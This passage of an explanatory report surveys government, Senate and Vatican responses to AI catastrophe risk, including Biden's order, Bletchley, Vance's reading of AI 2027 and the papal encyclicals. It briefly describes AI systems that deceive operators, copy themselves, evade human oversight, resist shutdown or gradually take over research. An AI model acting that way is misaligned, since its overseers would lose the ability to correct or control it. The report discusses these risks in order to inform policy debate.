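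He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would first learn to test the models. That approach is reasonable if the danger is some years away and the companies cooperate. But if the testers found a dangerous model in the meantime, ministers could only ask its maker to hold it back.

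### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order four days after Sunak's speech. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press what the president had seen and heard beforehand. His science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that three seconds of someone's voice are enough to fake a whole conversation. He worried about older people falling for phone scams, and believed the government had acted too late on social media. Labour and civil rights groups had also pressed the White House about discrimination and other present harms, but the article does not mention extinction.

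Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told reporters that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) went further, claiming that the film had helped inspire Biden's executive order on AI. Reed's remark doesn't support that, and Biden was already holding long meetings on AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in cinemas in July. Reed's account suggests that the film added to Biden's worry, but the order had other origins.

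The order's main safety provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The provision covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on biological data with more than a thousandth as many. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then among the most capable models, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models, which companies had to report while still planning them.

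The order's definition of a dangerous model covered systems that could help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, as well as systems that might evade "human control or oversight" by deceiving people. This last category is the clearest sign that the drafters had considered loss of control, whether or not Biden had. But they asked only for information, and nobody in the government gained the power to stop a training run or a release.

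### Bletchley and the new institute

Sunak's summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It recognizes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes, but does not use the word "extinction".

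The United States and China both joined the declaration. Sunak had invited China despite domestic objections, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Securing such wide agreement meant requiring very little of the signatories. The governments promised to study the risks, keep talking and act "as appropriate", and they encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans.

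On the summit's second day, the UK government announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models. The countries also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, as ministers told the UK Parliament. The report put into practice Sunak's proposal for an expert panel inspired by the IPCC. Von der Leyen had made a similar proposal in September.

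Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI industry. The technology ministry took back those jobs, and the safety researchers became a permanent body. The government had announced the funding a month before the extinction statement, so it was not responding to the statement, but it made the safety work permanent after months of such warnings.

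In a foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley who proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion": "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The plans that follow include ways to measure some of what worried Good. Testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself without help and to adapt when people try to intervene, and might also track how far AI could help build more powerful AI. The rest of the testing programme covered misuse, harm to society and the strength of companies' safeguards.

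The institute had expertise and money but no authority over companies. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator" and that it would not certify any system as safe or take any responsibility for release decisions. It depended on the companies for access to their models. The government promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

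### The Senate asks for a number

Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, he promised a series of forums on subjects from copyright to "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The doomsday session was held in private on 6 December 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the guests.

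In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer reminded guests at a Senate AI forum of that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He asked for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms", without more comparisons to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Then, according to people in the room quoted in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he asked everyone for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI would turn out disastrously for humanity. The answers were "all over the place", and some guests declined to give one. One participant found the exercise surreal. Schumer confirmed afterwards that the subject had come up but would not give his own figure.

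He also told reporters that some guests had been less alarmed than he expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the experts disagreed mainly about how near and how serious the threat from smarter-than-human AI was. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who helped run the forums, concluded from this that there are many levels of danger between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them. His conclusion was sensible, because a range of unexplained probabilities gives senators little basis for legislation.

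In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) told the group they could all agree that companies needed enforceable guardrails, and that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". He wanted the federal government to help ensure that this research happened quickly. This was a strong public position for the leader of the Senate.

Senators left the series optimistic. Fortune (2023) reported that Young had expected more argument about the role of government and was "frankly a little surprised" not to find it. An executive who attended another session noticed disagreement among the panellists but not among the senators. Mike Rounds, another Republican organizer, spoke of "five or six" bills. But the senators had agreed on broad subjects, without draft legislation in front of them that would impose burdens on anyone. In May 2024, the four organizers published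 a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left regulation to committees. Congress passed no law on frontier models that year or in the next two.

### The reversal

Voluntary promises reached their high point in May 2024 at the second summit, held in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four months later, the first serious attempt to turn such promises into American law failed in California.

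State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. The bill targeted catastrophes, which it defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, or an AI acting with little human supervision. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

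Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law based on a model's size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for high-risk decisions. Cheaper models caught up with older expensive ones within months, which gave his point about size some support. But the extinction warnings concern the most capable systems of their day, and those have remained expensive. A law based on use would suit hospitals and banks, but it would not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before anyone had put it to use.

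Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models a year later. The federal reversal was more complete. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. He could do this without Congress because Biden had issued the order on his own authority. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and a rule that would have made it permanent never took effect.

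The third summit met in Paris in February. Its French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and much of the programme covered investment and access to AI. Vice-President Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. About sixty governments and organizations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement left out Bletchley's language about catastrophic harm.

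The United States and Britain both refused to sign the text. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the refusal as a hint that Britain, too, now wanted innovation without the burden of regulation. The Labour government, in power since July 2024, said instead that the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal adequately with national security. Both explanations may be partly right. Labour had not introduced the binding rules it had promised for the makers of the most powerful models, which supports the first explanation, but its objection about national security was a call for more attention to danger.

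The same week, on 14 February, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Many people took the new name as the end of the Bletchley era. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and other parts of the ministry would handle bias.

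The institute therefore stopped working on present-day social harms and kept working on catastrophic ones. Critics who had complained since 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination had more reason to object than people who feared losing control of AI. Kyle's letter ends with the possibility that danger will come "from the models themselves", which he said Britain must not ignore. He took the point from the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley. eWeek reported that Kyle also insisted the institute's work "won't change", but its bias researchers' work did.

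### What outlived the change of mood

The early government efforts that lasted were mostly those that produce information. Bengio's report appeared in full in January 2025 and again in 2026. The Commerce Department had founded an American counterpart to the British institute at the time of Bletchley. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but continued to test models. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also remained in use after his order ended, because legislators in California and New York copied it into later state laws.

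One explanation is that governments found testing institutes easier to accept than limits on companies. An institute that tests models takes no decisions away from a company, and its findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons are useful even to a government that thinks extinction is far-fetched. The measures that would have constrained companies offered less to people who doubted the extinction risk, and each depended on one politician's signature.

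The British institute has since moved closer to the centre of government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government abolished the technology ministry and transferred AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In October the chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), more than the original taskforce started with.

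Ministers are also talking about loss of control again. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to explore whether its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. It is also considering how companies might report near misses, and preparing for incidents that involve AI agents acting on their own. Parliament has yet to see the details. Three years after the Bletchley summit, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still asking companies, rather than requiring them, to hold back systems they could not control: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

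## What did JD Vance do after reading AI 2027?

JD Vance, the US vice-president, is the most senior official on record as having read an AI catastrophe scenario. He brought up *AI 2027* in an interview in May 2025. He had given a fifteen-minute speech on AI in Paris that February, seven weeks before the scenario came out, so we can compare what he said before and after.

### Paris, before the scenario

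Vance told the AI Action Summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. His *Remarks* (2025) set out four aims for the administration: keep American AI the standard for the world, avoid regulation that could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure it creates jobs. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about that fear had missed the point. He also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. Opponents of AI rules often make this charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

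Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). But he also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) reports in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The danger he described at most length came from other governments. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and he promised to block such efforts.

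Before *AI 2027* came out, Vance was already enthusiastic about AI but suspicious of the companies that make it. When Trump chose him as running mate in July 2024, Nover (2024) described him as a fierce critic of Big Tech with strong ties to Silicon Valley. The investor Peter Thiel had employed him and put about $15 million into his 2022 Senate campaign. In March 2025 Vance spoke at a conference organized by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* describes the speech as an attempt to reconcile technology optimists such as Elon Musk with populists such as Steve Bannon. Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027* about two weeks later, on 3 April.

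### What Vance said in Rome

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Vance at the US embassy in Rome on 19 May 2025, the day after Pope Leo's inauguration. Vance had just met the pope. Four days earlier, Douthat had released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, under the title *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

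AI came up near the end of Douthat's interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat mentioned that his last guest had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom". He then asked Vance how likely an economic revolution was during Trump's term, and how much he worried about harm to culture and to people's sense of being useful.

Vance was calm about the economy. He recalled predictions that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, and said there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived. He thought truck drivers might work more efficient hours and get more sleep. Douthat pointed out that this implied slow change by the standards of current forecasts, and Vance agreed, which means he had read *AI 2027* without adopting its timetable.

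Vance worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young people were dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would become attached to chatbots designed to hold their attention and then find ordinary relationships unsatisfying. He also imagined a world "where there is no cybersecurity", in which bank accounts were no longer safe and AI had disrupted communications in space. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and moved on.

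Vance did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which the previous guest, Kokotajlo, had come to discuss. Vance did not say when he had read it, whether he had finished it or what he thought of its argument. He mentioned it right after saying he was "worried about this stuff", which suggests he took it seriously. But the worries he had just listed did not include AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

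Douthat then asked a question closer to the scenario, which was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said that if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI."

People who want a pause can take some encouragement from this answer. Vance left the idea open when he could easily have dismissed it, only three months after his Paris speech and after more than a decade in which Washington has treated almost every new technology as a contest with China. The less encouraging reading is that he weighed a pause against the risk of Chinese domination, and nearly any American politician will reject a pause on those terms.

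Vance's objection to a unilateral pause is serious, because if China continued, the United States would lose its lead and the danger would remain. But he spoke only of the risk of losing the race, not of the other risk in *AI 2027*, that America's own AI is misaligned and kills Americans and Chinese alike. He also assumed that China would decide separately, and did not discuss an agreement between the two countries, which the AI Futures Project later recommended in *AI 2040*.

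Vance then brought up the Church unprompted. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least not on the full scale that the changes from AI would require. He thought the Church could provide it, because that was what "the institution was built for in many ways". He said one of his prayers for the papacy was that Pope Leo would see this opportunity.

This fits the social harms Vance had described, since a pope may well be better placed than a vice-president to talk to teenagers about loneliness. It does not help with the pause, because no church can stop a company from training a model or check what China is doing, and Douthat had asked what the government could do. Vance also did not mean that the Church should decide policy. He had said earlier in the interview that a Catholic politician should make his own judgement, informed by the Church's teaching,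 and that simply obeying the pope would violate the Constitution.

### What the administration did next

The administration published its main statement of AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered it in January, and Vance told the Paris summit in February that the administration was already developing a plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Work on the plan had therefore begun, and its direction had been set, before *AI 2027* was published. Three other officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the published plan.

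The plan's more than 90 recommendations mostly dealt with faster innovation, data centres and energy, and exports of American technology. A few addressed concerns raised in *AI 2027*. The plan called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and it asked government testers to check frontier models for national security risks. But it justified the research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It did not cite the scenario or warn of extinction.

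The plan also advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out money. This was part of a longer campaign against state AI laws. On 22 May 2025, the day after Douthat's interview with Vance came out, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Varnham O'Regan in *Silicon Valley Searches for Its JD Vance Angle*, Meta, the weapons maker Anduril and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the provision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported it, while Bannon called it a giveaway. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court.

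In the fight over the bill, Vance carried messages between supporters of the ban on state AI laws and the Trump allies who opposed it, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, SarkariForms' repost of a *Wall Street Journal* report. It is hard to tell from this role what Vance himself thought. Someone alarmed by *AI 2027* might sensibly prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, but neither the proposed ban nor the December order included federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

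Vance took a more active part in April 2026. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, its model that finds security flaws on its own, he attended a White House briefing on what the newest models could do. On a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, he warned that such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not handle these attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Rubio, the secretary of state, were also on the call. According to the *Journal*, the call set off a scramble at the White House, which asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos and began considering formal oversight of the most advanced models. Sacks objected that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat".

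This is the clearest case of Vance acting on a fear about AI. It matches the cybersecurity fear he had described to Douthat just before mentioning the paper. However, the *Journal* and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* both attribute his alarm to the briefing. TheWrap calls him a former champion of deregulation who grew increasingly concerned after hearing about Mythos.

Vance's alarm did not turn into steady support for oversight. At a press briefing on 19 May, he declined to discuss the planned executive order in detail, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later, Trump called off the order. Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against it, and according to Semafor, White House officials who favour rapid AI development were receptive, including staff in Vance's office. Semafor does not give Vance's view of the order. Trump signed another order on 2 June, according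 to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks* (2026).

None of these decisions can be attributed to *AI 2027*. The Action Plan and the campaign against state laws continued the policy Vance had announced in Paris, and the April call was a response to an actual model.

### From the Air Force Academy to "dark energy"

At the same May briefing, reporters asked Vance about *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, which was due out six days later. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter and one of the most authoritative documents a pope issues. Vance expected it to be "very, very important" and to include some points he would agree with and some he might not (Colsy, 2026, *Vance says Pope Leo's AI encyclical will be 'very important'*). He said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation and had the balance right. After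 the encyclical came out, Vance read parts of it and some summaries, and called it "profound".

On 28 May, three days after Pope Leo published his encyclical, Vance addressed more than 900 graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy in Colorado. He told them that his biggest worry about AI was how it would change warfare, and that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death". He cited Leo's warning against leaving the most important decisions to digital technology. National Catholic Register's *Vance, Echoing Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Says Decisions About Life and Death* (2026) also records his concerns about the labour market, the distribution of resources, and people's social lives.

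In the speech, Vance warned officers not to hand decisions to machines. This differs from the loss of control that the forecasters fear, in which machines take control against people's wishes. A rule that a human must approve each strike would prevent the first kind of failure but do little about the second. Vance stated a public position that cadets could take as advice, but he did not announce such a rule.

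The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), published on 21 June, found it unclear how Vance's ideas might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, told the magazine he was not surprised that the administration had no plan. He added that no country seemed to have thought through what to do about AI's effects on workers. Douthat interviewed Vance again that month. The interview, published as *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, covered a peace deal with Iran, Vance's religious memoir and his disagreements with the pope. Neither man mentioned AI. Douthat chose the questions, but Vance had brought up *AI 2027* himself a year earlier.

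In September the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked Vance about the end times. Vance said he was unsure whether they had come, but would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". He then spoke of "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, citing a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. He called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts these remarks with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres.

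Judging by his examples, Vance's religious language was about people treating software as a person, not about the extinction that senior researchers were publicly warning of that month. His objection was much closer to what he had told Douthat about teenagers and chatbots. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his half-sceptical manner an act, useful to Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance may well have the next presidential election in mind, but he had voiced the worry about chatbots sixteen months earlier.

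### Did the scenario change his mind?

*AI 2027* may have changed Vance's outlook. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he dismissed hand-wringing about safety. In an interview in Rome that May, he admitted that he did not know whether the government could pause. A year later he was pressing company heads about dangerous models and telling officers never to submit to technology. He may also have held these views already, with the scenario only giving him an occasion to express them. The timing helps distinguish these explanations, because *AI 2027* appeared between the speech and the interview.

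| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | Rome, May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will never replace people | Optimistic, expects slow change | Names the labour market as a concern (May) |
| Rival states | Will block hostile states from misusing AI | Fears China would not join a pause | Wants to win the AI race (May) |
| Cyberattacks | Mentions theft of AI and data | Fears the end of cybersecurity | Warns company heads of attacks (April) |
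| A pause | Opposes restricting development | Does not know whether it is possible | Speaks of balancing safety and innovation (May) |

Vance contradicted the scenario's claims about jobs as firmly after reading it as before. He did not list the labour market among his concerns until a year later, in a speech that cited the encyclical. The reason he gave for doubting a pause was the rivalry with China, which he had already stressed in Paris. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, a conservative attack on the administration's technology allies in the magazine Chronicles, goes further and describes his views as identical to those of the investor Marc Andreessen and unchanged since Paris. That fairly describes the policy Vance supported in 2025, but it cannot explain the call in April 2026.

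Vance's uncertainty about a pause and the strength of his fear about cybersecurity do seem new in the Rome interview. He expressed the uncertainty in answer to a direct question, which nobody had asked him in Paris. His fear about cybersecurity is the best evidence that *AI 2027* influenced him, since hacking by AI is prominent in the scenario and he mentioned the paper moments later. But hacking by AI was also a common concern among security officials, who brief the vice-president.

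The timing therefore supports the second reading for 2025, but the changes in 2026 followed other events more closely. Vance called the company heads after a briefing on what a real model could do, and he spoke to the cadets three days after the pope published on the same subject. He may have taken the briefing more seriously because he had already read a story in which AI learns to hack. The case for lasting influence depends on that being true, but he has not said that it is.

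## What has the Catholic Church said about AI catastrophe?

The Vatican had been working on AI for at least five years when Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he hoped the Church would offer moral leadership on the subject. Pope Francis welcomed the Rome Call, a set of ethical principles for AI, in 2020 and spoke about AI to G7 leaders in 2024. In January 2025, two Vatican departments wrote that the danger of AI threatening humanity's survival deserved serious attention. Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical.

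Both popes treated catastrophe as one danger among several, and seldom as the main one. They wrote and spoke more about who controls the machines and what happens to people whose lives depend on their output. Those concerns only partly overlap with the forecasts.

### Francis at the G7

White (2024), in *Pope to G7*, called Francis's address of 14 June 2024 historic because no pope had spoken at a G7 summit before. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* that Francis read out only part of his five-page text because speakers had a time limit. The whole text went into the official record.

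Pope Francis's full speech, in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), starts from the idea that AI is above all a tool. Francis said that people used the first flint knives both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other, and that nuclear fusion could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to ashes. On this view, whether AI does good or harm depends on its users.

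Francis then described a difference that weakens the comparison. A knife stays under its user's control, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, "make choices independent of the person". He distinguished these choices, in which a machine picks among options using fixed criteria or statistics, from decisions, which also require practical wisdom. He thought only people have that wisdom. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from categories such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, but people can change in ways that no category predicts.

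He concluded from this that people must keep control over what AI programs choose, and that "human dignity itself depends on it". He asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Francis came much closer to the forecasts in one passage. He said that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI would fully control whether it was put to good use, especially since AI programs would probably soon communicate directly with each other "to improve their performance". He also noted that programmers themselves struggle to understand how the most sophisticated algorithms reach their results. Together, these remarks describe the start of an AI catastrophe scenario, in which opaque systems improve one another with nobody fully in charge, but Francis did not describe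 a catastrophe.

But Francis also said in the speech that generative AI is not really generative, because it develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds. If that were right, the forecasters would have little to worry about, since an AI that cannot have new ideas cannot take over AI research. OpenAI has since used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that he was wrong. His argument about control does not depend on this claim and has held up better.

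### What *Antiqua et Nova* says about existential risk

Seven months later the Vatican itself used the term "existential risk" in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a 117-paragraph doctrinal note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça signed the note, and Francis approved it. It ranks below an encyclical but is official teaching.

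The term appears in paragraph 101, in a passage on war. The cardinals argue that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They write that some AI researchers therefore fear the technology could act in ways that threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". The cardinals say this danger "demands serious attention", and they link it to earlier Church teaching on weapons whose destructive power nobody can control. They repeat a call from the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of bishops in the 1960s, for an entirely new attitude to war.

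The cardinals endorse the worry about extinction, but their reasoning is unusual. They describe extinction as the extreme end of a progression that begins with armed drones. Bensinger and colleagues argue that the danger comes from a highly capable system with the wrong goals, whether or not anyone meant it as a weapon. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would address much of what paragraph 101 describes, but it would not stop a company from training a superintelligence to do scientific research.

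The next paragraph limits the endorsement by saying that the theoretical risks deserve attention, but "the more immediate and pressing concern" is what malicious people might do with AI. The cardinals call AI "an extension of human power" and point to the atrocities of the past. This is a reasonable judgement about the evidence, since people have often misused tools and no machine has ever wiped out its makers. But it depends on AI being a tool like any other, and Francis had told the G7 that AI was a more complex kind of tool because it can make choices independently of its user. To the extent that he was right, past human misuse of tools is an incomplete guide to the danger.

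The cardinals discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) in paragraph 104, in a passage on people's relationship with God. They describe AGI as hypothetical and mention the optimism it inspires in some scientists and futurists. They do not connect AGI with the existential risk they described three paragraphs earlier. They warn against idolatry, saying that people who look to AI for meaning, or treat it as a being greater than themselves, end up worshipping something they made, and humanity becomes "enslaved to its own work".

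This warning is about people giving up control willingly and by degrees, whereas the forecasters usually have in mind a system that takes control against people's wishes. But gradual surrender can make such a takeover easier. In *AI 2027*, people hand AI research to the machines one stage at a time because each stage is useful, and by the time anyone considers stopping, the machines already do most of the work. The cardinals' observation that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines would also fit the middle of that scenario.

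The cardinals also deny that AI is intelligent in the full human sense. In a footnote, they add that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", meaning that it would perform the tasks of a mind without being one. This distinction is important to theology but has little bearing on the forecasts, because a system needs no inner life to break into a power grid or resist being switched off. Someone can accept what the cardinals write about the soul and still expect humans to lose control of AI.

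Francis died in April 2025, three months after approving the note.

### *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. He deliberately signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, from which modern Catholic social teaching descends. The new encyclical is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, and it focuses mainly on human dignity and the concentration of power.

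Leo's view of the technology is closer to the safety researchers' than the cardinals' was. In paragraph 98 he describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than built, and as poorly understood. That is accurate. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and the training process then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Engineers don't write those numbers by hand, so they cannot simply look up why a model behaved as it did. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe relies on the same fact, because developers who cannot inspect what a model has learned cannot be sure that its goals are the ones they intended.

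In paragraph 106 Leo defends a slower pace, which some people also want because they fear extinction. Researchers want time to solve alignment, while people mainly concerned with justice want time for workers to adapt and for parliaments to legislate. A slower pace would help with both, so the two groups could support it together without agreeing on which matters more. They could split over when to speed up again, because a government might settle the question of jobs long before anyone solved alignment, or the other way round.

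In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. The usual definition of alignment does not specify whose intentions the system pursues or whether anyone else has agreed to them, so a perfectly aligned superintelligence that belonged to a tyrant would carry out the tyrant's wishes. The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion in its scenario *AI 2027*. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a few of them end up with power.

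Some of the power that worries Leo contributes to the danger that worries AI safety researchers, because a small number of executives and officials already decide how fast to develop AI, how much risk to accept and what to disclose, before anyone has solved alignment. A safety researcher could answer that the pope has the problems in the wrong order, because if nobody can align a superintelligence, nobody's values will govern it, and it is premature to argue over whose should. That answer is strong if the choice can wait until alignment is solved, but these executives and officials are making decisions before then.

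### What it means to "disarm" AI

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo explains his demand for "disarming" AI. When he presented the text in the Vatican's New Synod Hall on 25 May, he described a "disturbing conviction" that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed" (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Vatican, 2026). He said he knew the word was strong and had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences.

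He compared disarming AI to nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked. He said every great technical power needs moral judgement and public control. Disarming AI, in his sense, means freeing it from ways of thinking that make it an "instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He did not propose getting rid of AI, and said that, like nuclear energy, it should serve everyone.

The comparison puts AI on the same moral level as nuclear weapons, as the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement did in 2023 when it placed AI beside nuclear war. It is less precise as a guide to policy. Governments can count warheads and send inspectors to watch their destruction, but they cannot count the ways of thinking behind a technology, and the same chips that train a medical model can train one that finds security flaws. A minister who wanted to follow Leo would know which attitudes he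 considers wrong but would still have to decide what to ban. The exception is autonomous weapons, which Francis had already asked to have banned.

Leo said the encyclical grew out of listening. Engineers had told him about technologies that could relieve immense suffering, and parents and teachers had told him about their fears for the young. Others had told him about algorithms that use biased data to block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security. Of the concerns he relayed, the closest to a loss of control was about increasingly autonomous weapons, which he called "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". In the address he did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and he told his audience not to fear AI.

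These examples help explain why power is so prominent. *Rerum novarum* responded to the power that factory owners held over workers, who had little means of resisting it, and Leo XIV sees a change of similar size, "with perhaps even greater consequences". Someone denied medical treatment by an algorithm is in much the same position as those workers. Francis had already said at the G7 that no innovation is neutral, because every technology lets some people do things and prevents others from doing things, and so always contains an arrangement of power.

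*Antiqua et Nova* argues from human dignity, holding that human lives are valuable whatever their economic output. It warns that as AI grows more powerful, human labour may lose its economic value, and that a society devoted to efficiency will then treat people as a cost to cut. For the Church, something has gone badly wrong well before the death or permanent loss of control that forecasters mean by catastrophe.

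Francis told the G7 that making people depend on the choices of machines would condemn humanity to "a future without hope", and he made no exception for machines that choose well. By that standard, the happier ending, in which everybody lives comfortably under the guidance of superintelligent systems, is also a failure, and a technical fix for alignment would not prevent it.

### Olah and the commission

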